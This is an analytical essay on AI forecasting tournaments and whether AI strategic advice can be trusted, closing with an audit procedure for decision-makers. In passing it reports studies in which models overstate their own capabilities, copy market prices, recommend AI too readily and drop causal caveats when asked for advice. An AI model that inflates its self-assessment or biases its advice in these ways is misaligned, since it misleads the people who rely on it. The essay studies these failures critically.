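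AI systems also rose quickly in the Cup. An entry from the forecasting company Preseen came third in spring 2026. In July, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reported that Metaculus forecasters gave a bot a 15% chance of winning the summer Cup. The news agency AFP reported that AI systems took the top two places when it ended in September, the first win for an AI.

### Why "no significant difference" is not equality

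A p-value of 0.935 means that if bots and Pros were equally good, luck alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed 93.5% of the time. It is not the probability that they are equally good. Many other true gaps would also fit the summer data. The interval runs from about −7 to 6, so the Pros could be giving actual outcomes 6% or 7% more probability than the bots, or the bots could be ahead by nearly as much.

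In the fourth quarter of 2024, the bots scored −8.9, and their difference from the Pros just missed significance (p = 0.079). The Pros clearly won the next two tournaments, so it would have been a mistake to read this result as parity.

To show that two teams are practically equal, researchers have to decide in advance how large a gap they will treat as negligible, then check that the whole interval falls within that limit. With a limit of 5 points either way, the spring result would pass and the summer result would fail, even though the summer gap was smaller. The summer estimate was less precise because scores varied more from question to question. If future scores varied as they did in spring, narrowing the interval to 2 points either side of the estimate would take about 320 shared questions, roughly three times as many as the Pros answered.

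The ForecastBench comparison is even less certain. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi's system and between 0.14 and 0.16 for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. The lower figures are weak evidence that the superforecasters were better, so calling those systems "indistinguishable" is accurate but generous. The institute warns that the comparison depends on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable as the human forecasts age. It announced a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026.

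Half of the superforecasters' overall score also depends on just 57 resolved market questions, as Dominus points out. Their published index on those questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6 between April and August 2026, although their forecasts had not changed. The formula includes the average difficulty of every market question on the benchmark, and that average had risen. Scores from different months are therefore not directly comparable.

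Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) objects that the superforecasters of 2024 worked largely alone and updated little, whereas they normally discuss and revise their forecasts in teams. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer. FutureEval's Pros do work as a team, and they still finished level with the bots in 2026. In Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, some superforecasters also object that AI developers can make many attempts. The best of several hundred entries probably owes some of its score to luck.

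Luck matters in the Cup too, because it has only fifty questions. Partway through the summer season, only four of the spring top ten, two people and two bots, were in the top ten again, and one of Preseen's bots had dropped to 40th. AI systems took the top two places in one season, which is striking, but it does not establish that they are better forecasters than the people just below them.

### Seeing the crowd's forecast

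Ben Stewart, commenting as a non-specialist, raised an objection that would apply even if parity were certain. The leading ForecastBench systems have access to the crowd's forecast. People would most like to use an AI forecaster on their own questions, which have no crowd forecast, and a system that needs one would be much less useful there.

Stewart is right about the rules of the Tournament leaderboard, the basis for the parity announcement. But the superforecasters also saw market prices. Dominus found a price on all 90 market questions in their set, and one superforecaster wrote that "the current market price of 36% is about right". The access was fair to both sides, but the result does not show how well either would have done without market prices.

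FutureEval keeps the Pros' forecasts private to prevent copying. This is a stronger safeguard but not a complete one, because bots can search the web and may find odds on similar questions. Some questions have also appeared on Metaculus' main site, where Metaculus often hides the crowd forecast at first and scores participants at the moment it appears. For example, Metaculus (2026) hid the crowd forecast on a question about the summer Cup. A bot competing under those rules cannot simply repeat the Metaculus crowd forecast, but it can look for prices elsewhere.

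The price makes an enormous difference to simple models. ForecastBench ran its own baseline models on identical market questions with and without it, and Dominus compared the results on the Brier Index (higher is better):

| Forecast | Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| Baseline models without the price | 51.5 |
| Baseline models with the price | 68.1 |
| Exact copy of the price shown | 70.9 |
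| Exact copy of the price on the due date | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters' median | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

The baseline models barely beat a constant answer of 50% when they weren't given the market price. Their forecasts were still less accurate than the price itself when it was provided. Bastani and colleagues had already reported that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions.

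These models had no search tools, so the gap of nearly 17 points overstates how much a system like Cassi's depends on the price. Copying the price cannot fully explain Cassi's score, even if the system had looked up the latest one. Dominus tested 527 entries and found that 442 were significantly less accurate than the market. Only Cassi's system and the superforecasters were significantly more accurate, and neither result remains significant after correcting for the number of tests. Dominus argues that these two don't need the correction because other people had singled them out beforehand. The comparison puts the other entries at a slight disadvantage because it uses the due-date price, which was more accurate than the one they saw.

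The institute replied to Dominus that Tournament systems have tools, so the price on the due date is the right standard for them. Under the adjusted score, a forecaster gains credit only by improving on the market. This addresses the worry that a system could win by copying the market, but not Stewart's question about forecasts made without a price. The institute also plans to retire the Baseline leaderboard, which provides some of the evidence on that question. Bastani and colleagues expect more capable models to look for prediction markets unprompted, which could make the price harder to hide.

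According to Good Judgment, the Financial Times tested an AI system on US interest-rate decisions and found that it did as well as the market but no better. In explaining its April 2026 forecast, the system wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers", so it may have followed the news only through traders' reactions to it.

Imitating a crowd does not guarantee success. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus' own studies, describes a prompt meant to move GPT-4.1's forecasts closer to the crowd's. On live questions in late 2025, the model averaged 2.76 points with that prompt and 4.71 with the ordinary one. The difference may be noise, but it does not support the idea that bots do well on FutureEval by approximating the crowd.

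### Base rates or fresh research

A forecaster can also do well in these contests by knowing how rarely things change. In the spring FutureEval tournament, 67% of the yes-or-no questions resolved "no". Metaculus in effect gives its own bots a prior by telling them, in their standard prompt, that good forecasters "put extra weight on the status quo outcome". Base rates are even more useful on ForecastBench's dataset questions, which the institute says may give language models an advantage. AI systems matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May 2026, before they did so overall.

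Live tests have given different results on how much research helps. In spring 2026, Metaculus ran the older model DeepSeek-R1 with eleven search set-ups, including one with no research. The bot averaged 3.23 points with the news service AskNews, more than with no research, but the 95% intervals overlapped. A paired comparison on the same questions would be more sensitive and might have shown a clear benefit. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that removing search from the AIA Forecaster system made its Brier score 3.6 times as high in a live test. Search can find market prices as well as news, so this result does not isolate the value of news.

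Surveys of bot makers suggest that both base rates and research matter. Among the prize winners of late 2025, those who said they calculated base rates rigorously tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.38). Across all 39 respondents, bots that used more research sources also tended to score higher (0.42). These are only correlations, and they may not persist. In the spring 2026 survey, none of the 33 features Metaculus tested was significantly associated with performance after correction for the number of tests.

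In 2025, Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, wrote that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. A year later, in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), he judged that they were close. He had doubted that language models could produce new insights at the edge of human knowledge, but then they began to solve important open problems in mathematics. He also came to think that intuitive judgment matters less in forecasting than he had believed. People often rely on it because a full analysis would take too long, whereas an AI agent can do in half an hour what would take him a week.

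Part of the advantage de Neufville describes comes from better priors, since an agent can look up a historical base rate for almost every step of a forecast, and the rest comes from fresh evidence. For one Cup question, Preseen's agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic, and for another it monitored Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans. An agent can therefore find evidence few people would look for, but the examples don't show whether it gives that evidence the right weight. De Neufville still sees agents misapply probability, trust their reasoning too much and miss connections that other forecasters make. He describes the Cup results as closer to an exhibition match than a strict test.

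### Scoring forecasts before and after the news

Good Judgment gives an example of how updating might be tested. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, futures traders increasingly bet that the US Federal Reserve would stop raising interest rates. Superforecasters barely changed their forecasts because the Fed had not signalled that it would stop, and they were right. Good Judgment argues that an AI which follows market trackers could not have avoided shifting with the market. But Good Judgment chose the case after it knew the outcome, and no AI system took part.

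A tournament could test this properly by scoring people and models on the same questions shortly before and shortly after a major news event. The event should have a fixed date and an uncertain result, such as a court ruling or the first round of an election. The questions should stay open well beyond the event. For an election, organisers could ask whether the next government will pass a budget by June, rather than who will win the first round. They should choose the questions in advance, because picking them afterwards would favour cases where the news was dramatic and make cautious forecasters look slow to update.

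Organisers would have to hide outside crowd forecasts from participants in both rounds. They could write questions that no market covers and remove betting odds from search results. The Pros would also have to work separately, since a colleague's forecast is a small crowd forecast. In the second round, organisers could show a randomly chosen half of the participants a privately collected crowd forecast. Comparing the two halves would show how much each kind of forecaster relies on crowd forecasts.

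The ceasefire example from earlier, where a report should raise the forecast from 20% to 60% and its absence should lower it to 10%, shows how the results would separate the explanations. Over many such questions, with a crowd that weighs the news correctly, the expected Brier scores are:

| Forecaster | Before the news | After, crowd hidden | After, crowd shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the base rate | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
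| Copies the crowd when it can | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Follows the evidence | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

A contest cannot distinguish these forecasters if it scores only forecasts made before the news. If it scores forecasts made afterwards but displays the crowd's forecast, a forecaster who copies the crowd looks as good as one who follows the evidence. Only the scores in the middle column separate them. A tournament would need about 180 independent questions for an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of 0.04, because that improvement is small compared with the luck in individual outcomes.

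To measure how much forecasts drift or vary by chance, the tournament should include some questions unrelated to the event and have each model answer several times per round. Each model should also answer the second round both with and without its earlier notes, which would show whether seeing its first forecast makes it update less. People cannot forget their first forecast, so the human comparison would need a separate group who forecast only after the event.

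Existing contest results contain little information about how often or how far people and bots revise their forecasts. FutureEval scores each forecast once, when the question closes, and ForecastBench takes a single forecast on each market question. Neither reports revisions. Earlier research found that accurate people tend to make small, frequent updates, and that one recent model's updates were about three quarters as large as the market's, but those findings come from different questions. In one case from Good Judgment, superforecasters stayed at 100% before the Fed's September 2025 rate cut, while an AI system dipped below 90% before moving back up. Metaculus often shares data with researchers, who could at least measure how much the Pros revise during their three days.

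*July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), from the political science project Bright Line Watch, lists forecasts by experts, the Metaculus community and three AI systems, and marks the questions whose status has since changed. The forecasts date from different days and do not all cover the same questions, which limits direct comparison. They are close to the first round of a test that measures updating, but the project would need to ask the same forecasters again after a major event, without showing them each other's answers.

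## What this means for trusting AI advice on strategy

Strategic advice often lacks the deadline and eventual answer that a tournament question has. A company deciding whether to launch a product now or wait a year needs two *conditional forecasts*, which are probabilities of an outcome if some other event or action occurs. One is the chance of success if it launches now, and the other is the chance if it waits. Success may take years to show, and few companies may have faced a similar choice. The company will also see only the result of the option it picks, so nobody can check the other forecast.

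Simulations avoid that last problem because researchers can replay the same situation. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) tested 24 models on Freeciv, a strategy game in which five computer-controlled civilisations compete. They paused eight games, gave the models a written report on each, and replayed each game 1,000 times to estimate the true probabilities. When forecasting 150 turns ahead, the models set their upper estimates far too low. Outcomes should exceed a forecaster's 75th percentile about 25% of the time, but they exceeded the models' 75th percentile 56% of the time.

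In a city-building game, every model overestimated rare events, giving average probabilities of 5% to 30% to events with an average true probability of 1.5%. Both errors matter in strategy, where plans often depend on distant growth or unlikely disasters. However, the team mostly ran the models at their lowest reasoning settings, so the forecasts might improve with more reasoning.

### The difference between two forecasts

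Suppose a well-informed forecaster gives the product a 45% chance of becoming profitable if the company launches now and 55% if it waits. If the options cost the same and would earn the same profit, the company should wait. A model's stance can affect this advice in different ways:

| Stance | Launch now | Wait | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 55% | Wait |
| Adds 15 points to both options | 60% | 70% | Wait |
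| Adds 15 points to launching now | 60% | 55% | Launch now |

The general optimist in the second row is wrong about both options but still gives the right advice, because the gap between its forecasts hasn't changed. The model in the last row favours quick action, which reverses the choice. Yet it is the more accurate forecaster, since one of its forecasts is exactly right, so a good accuracy score doesn't guarantee good advice.

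An error that affects both options equally is harmless only when the company is choosing between those two. If the product needs a 65% chance of success to be worth funding, the optimist's 70% would lead the company to fund a product it should drop. A stance can also shrink the gap between the two forecasts. Adding 2 to the log-odds of both gives 86% and 90%, which keeps their order but cuts the gap from 10 points to 4. That could change the decision if waiting is expensive.

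Even an accurate conditional forecast can lead to a bad decision. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, gives the example of asking whether the US economy is more likely to be bad if the Democrats win an election. A bad economy might help them win and then continue, so the answer could be "yes" even if electing them did no harm. Similarly, companies may delay a launch because their product isn't ready, so their failures are weak evidence of how waiting would affect a company with a finished product.

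A decision-maker needs a *causal* forecast, which compares what would happen under each option with everything else unchanged. When users control the condition, such as which supplier to hire, FutureSearch's guide *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* tells them to choose a separate tool that forecasts the outcome under each alternative.

Asking for advice may make models less careful about cause and effect. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) gave four models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.5, the same statistical relationship in 480 trials. Half of the prompts were requests for academic scrutiny and half were requests for practical recommendations. The models warned about the limits of the causal evidence less often when asked for recommendations. It would be safer to ask whether the evidence supports a causal claim before asking what to do.

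### Advice that ignores the details

Language models can give one-sided business advice. Rogelberg (2026), in *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere*, reports on a study led by Esade Business School in Barcelona that ran seven models through 15,000 simulations. The models had to choose between two strategies, such as using technology to replace workers or to support them. The researchers expected the choices to vary with the details of each scenario, but the models usually favored the same strategy. Rewording the prompt or asking for pros and cons often did not remove the preference.

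Such a preference could be a sensible prior if supporting workers leads to better outcomes at most companies. The study had no outcome data to check this, but its results are a good reason to change the details and see whether the advice changes too.

In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) asked leading language models for investment advice, then fitted simple statistical models to the answers to find which details about the client influenced them. The client's stated risk tolerance largely determined the recommended investments, and other relevant facts contributed little. Web search reduced this problem but did not remove it. A long recommendation that seems personal may therefore depend mostly on one line of the client's description.

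Models also seem better at writing a plan than at revising it when circumstances change. *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (2026) notes in its review of earlier benchmarks that leading models can produce coherent business strategies but struggle to adapt them and to respond to competitors.

### Whether a good record carries over

If nobody can score an AI system's strategic advice, its record on other questions may be the best evidence of whether to trust it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) suggests that a system could build a strong forecasting record and answer hard questions whose answers people can later verify. People could then trust it on controversial questions that are harder to check. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect users to prefer honest and reliable models, which would reward developers for building them. But that incentive will be weakest on strategic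 questions, because users can't easily tell which advice was reliable.

Some evidence suggests that forecasting skill carries over from one kind of question to another. In ForecastBench-Sim, the models that did best in simulated worlds tended to do best in Metaculus FutureEval, with a correlation of 0.90. But the correlation was no longer statistically clear once the team controlled for the models' overall capability, so it may reflect general ability more than forecasting skill. A model can also rank above other models on a new kind of question and still be too inaccurate to rely on.

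How much to trust an AI system's strategy advice depends on what produced its forecasting record. Some of the best tournament systems had access to market prices, and base rates helped on many questions. A company's private decision has no market price and may have no useful base rate. The ability to find and weigh evidence should carry over better to such decisions, but a tournament score does not show how much that ability contributed.

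Alexander lists several steps between tournament success and useful advice, starting with conditional forecasts. In tests by the Forecasting Research Institute about a year before his article, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions.

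In the Freeciv tests, the models made a forecast, and then the team revealed one true fact about what happened later in the game and asked the same question again. When the fact should have changed the probability by more than 5 points, the models moved their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time. But they often moved them by the wrong amount, so on average the new forecasts were no better than the old ones.

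Most of the error seems to have come from the models' priors. The team scored each forecast by its squared gap from the true probability, so lower is better. The models averaged 0.119 after being given the new fact. Forecasts that ignored the fact would have scored 0.064 using the base rate from other games, and 0.015 using the correct prior. These errors can matter less to someone choosing between two options, because knowing which is better can be enough, even when both forecasts are too high or too low. The size of the difference still matters when one option costs more.

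A strategic choice is an intervention, and the team tested how well language models forecast the effects of interventions in a simulated epidemic. The models forecast infections with and without a vaccination campaign that reached 25%, 50% or 90% of the population. All 23 models with complete answers did better than a baseline that ignored the vaccine. Without vaccination, however, only 7 of 24 did better than standard epidemic equations applied to the same report. A company with a good model of its own market may likewise do better to use that model and ask the AI to check the model's assumptions.

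An earlier version of the paper, also called *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), describes a control from a small Freeciv pilot with Claude Opus 4.5. Adding an empty condition to the question barely changed the model's accuracy, but adding a real intervention made it much worse. The model seems to have misjudged what the intervention would do, since the conditional wording alone didn't cause the drop.

Games can be replayed exactly, so they also allow direct tests of causal forecasts. In the real world, an AI could make forecasts for many combinations of circumstances and compare the forecasts for combinations that differ only in the decision. Alexander says that at least one company tries something like this, but that no study shows how well it works.

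Harford raises two concerns that would remain even if the forecasts were accurate. Forecasts can influence what they predict, and some of the world's most powerful companies control the systems that make the forecasts. The influence can also be accidental. If a model predicts that a product will fail and the company cuts the product's marketing budget in response, its failure will seem to confirm the forecast.

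Harford also worries that decision-makers lose the benefit of thinking a problem through. A planning exercise brings experts and managers together to consider possible futures, and that can be more valuable than the resulting forecast. He mentions research by Philip Tetlock and others which found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tended to reduce political polarisation. A company can keep some of this benefit by having its managers write down their own forecasts before they see the model's.

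### Picking winners on Kickstarter

The closest thing to a direct test of strategic judgment compared models with people who evaluate business ideas. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) chose 30 US technology projects that were raising money on Kickstarter in late 2025. All had launched after the models' training data ended, and the team registered every prediction before the fundraising closed. Models and people read the same anonymous summaries of about 500 words, which left out how much each project had raised so far.

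Each model compared every project with every other in both orders, a total of 870 comparisons, and chose which would raise more. The team turned the wins into a ranking. It built another ranking from the choices of 346 managers, who each compared three pairs. Three investors with MBA training also ranked all 30 projects without using any technology. These are some of the results:

| Forecaster | Rank correlation with money raised | Pairs in the right order |
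|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.74 | 79% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% |
| Managers combined | 0.19 | 56% |
| Worst investor | 0.04 | 52% |

Gemini's lead over the managers was statistically clear, but its lead over the best investor was not (p = 0.063). Picking the best of many models after the results are known also makes the winner look better than it is. That selection can't explain the whole result, because 19 models had an average correlation of 0.51, slightly above the best investor's. The team repeated the test on 26 other projects, using only models, and the correlations were slightly lower.

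Investors care most about finding the few big successes, and the human ranking changes when forecasters are scored on how much money their top five picks raised. The managers' picks raised 85% as much as the five most successful projects, against 50% for the best investor's picks. Several models also scored above 83%. But the five most successful projects raised nearly 90% of all the money, so one lucky or unlucky pick can change this score a great deal.

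The result supports using models to screen proposals, but fundraising is only a partial stand-in for strategy. A project can raise plenty of money and never deliver a good product. Csaszar and colleagues note that the contest also leaves out rivals who respond to a company's decisions, the company's ability to carry out a plan, and long time horizons. The models predicted which project would do better but weren't asked what a founder should change.

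The contest does not show whether the models followed the evidence in each summary. They may have relied on a prior about which kinds of gadget usually do well on Kickstarter, which would be good for this task but useless for many others. Rerunning the contest with only each project's product category would show how much the other details added. The results are also a reason to be cautious about extending trust from one task to another, because Claude models ranked near the bottom of the field even though they were among the strongest on most common benchmarks.

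### Questions about AI itself

Advice about AI may also be biased, because models learn from text full of claims about AI and the companies that train them profit when people use it. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models for five recommendations on what to study, which career to choose, where to invest or what business to start. The questions did not mention AI, but it appeared in 75% of the lists and usually came first when it did. There is no correct share to compare this with, and AI may have been a good recommendation in many cases.

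The team also tested salary estimates by pairing AI jobs with other jobs in the same occupation, industry and state, then asking the models to estimate the salary under each job title with the other details unchanged. The AI title alone raised the estimate by about 10%, although pay for the jobs differed by only 2.7% in official wage records. This kind of bias towards one option can reverse a choice between two careers.

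The gap may overstate the bias. The records give a standard wage used in US visa applications, which could miss differences in pay between people in the same occupation. The study also doesn't identify a cause. Enthusiastic articles about AI could produce the same bias without developers intending it.

Forecasts of AI progress seem to err in the opposite direction. According to Alexander, the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In summer 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. OpenAI published a solution to one in September. One surprise is weak evidence of bias, but repeated errors in the same direction are stronger evidence. Alexander also says some experts don't think there is a problem, and the survey that Epoch AI reviewed found errors in both directions.

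*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) recorded several models' forecasts of future benchmark scores. GPT-5.4 made the most optimistic forecasts, predicting that the best score with tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test across many subjects, would rise from 64.7% in spring 2026 to 82% by October 2027. A straight line between those points gives about 71% for November 2026. That month, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2% with tools, slightly ahead of even this forecast. Progress could still slow as scores approach the maximum.

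These results are compatible because a model can recommend AI too readily to someone choosing a career and still underestimate how quickly AI will improve. Its stance on one question about AI may therefore be a poor guide to its stance on another.

A company deciding whether to give a project to an AI system also needs to know whether the system can do the work. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to predict whether they would succeed at a task. All of them were overconfident, and several leading models became more so as they worked through tasks with many steps. Newer models may predict their own success more accurately, but a small trial project would be better evidence than the model's own forecast.

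Developers' interests are most direct in regulation, and none of these studies scored forecasts about it. Researchers could ask models from several companies to forecast safety, prices and innovation with and without a proposed rule, then change only the name of the company that the rule would restrict. If each model predicted more harm when the rule restricted its own developer, the developer's interests would be a plausible explanation. If all the models gave similar answers, the cause could be either shared training text or good evidence.

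### An audit for decision-makers

A decision-maker can check whether advice depends on the facts of the case by changing what the model reads. Asking the model to explain itself is less useful, because written reasoning can leave out what moved a forecast. The company in the earlier example would start by defining success and setting a date for it. It would then ask for the probability of success under each option, with everything else unchanged, and try the following variations:

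1. Ask without the company's documents, then ask again with them in a fresh chat.
2. Reverse the question by asking for the chance of failure, and list the options in the opposite order.
3. Replace the most important documents with equally detailed ones that point the other way.
4. Ask models from several developers.
5. Remove market prices and other people's forecasts from the material, then put them back.
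6. Record each forecast with the date, the model and the material it read.

The company needs more than one answer to each question. If forecasts vary from run to run as much as those of Murphy's agent did, single runs will rank two options in the wrong order about 23% of the time when the true gap between them is 10 points. Averaging ten runs for each option cuts this to about 1%. If the model can search the web, the company should turn search off for the first three checks, because the model may otherwise find the missing information itself.

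Here is what the first three checks might show, with invented numbers:

| What the model read | Launch now | Wait | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No documents | 52% | 50% | +2 |
| The documents | 44% | 56% | −12 |
| The documents, with the question reversed | 42% | 53% | −11 |
| Opposite documents | 58% | 47% | +11 |

The third row subtracts each chance of failure from 100% so that the rows are comparable. The preference for waiting comes from the documents, because it is absent without them, barely changes when the question is reversed, and becomes a preference for launching when the evidence is reversed. The company would be justified in treating the advice as a reading of the documents, and should then check whether the documents are right.

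If the gap had stayed near −12 in every row, the advice would be the model's prior. It could still be good advice, but the company should ask for and check the base rate behind it, and shouldn't pay for a longer analysis of its documents by the same model. If the gap changed a lot when the question was reversed, the company should average the two versions and treat the options as tied unless the remaining gap is clearly larger than that change.

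The numbers also show how strongly the model weighed the evidence. The documents lowered the chance of success for an immediate launch from 52% to 44%, a change of about 0.32 in log-odds. This is the right amount if the company is about 1.4 times as likely to have such documents before a failed launch as before a successful one. Managers who know how reliable their market research is can judge whether that ratio is too low.

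Agreement among several models justifies only a little extra confidence, because they are trained on similar text and can share errors. Disagreement is often more informative. If one model recommends launching and another recommends waiting, the company can ask each for forecasts of the intermediate steps, such as when a rival will enter the market, and investigate the step on which they differ most.

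A company's own decision will rarely have a crowd forecast, but some of the things it depends on might, such as future interest rates or an election result. If the model's forecast moves close to the crowd's once the model is shown it, the company should give the model little credit on that question and use the crowd forecast directly, which would have beaten most of the entries Dominus tested. If the model's forecast stays different, it may reflect something traders have missed, but only the model's past results can show how much weight it deserves.

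The company can also ask for forecasts of early milestones under the option it chooses, such as sales in the first three months, and score them once the results are known. After enough decisions, it will have a track record on the kinds of questions it faces, which is a better reason to trust the model than a tournament ranking. That record will cover only the options the company chose. Where it can try two options at once, for example by launching in a random half of its cities and waiting in the rest, it can also check whether the model predicted the difference in results.
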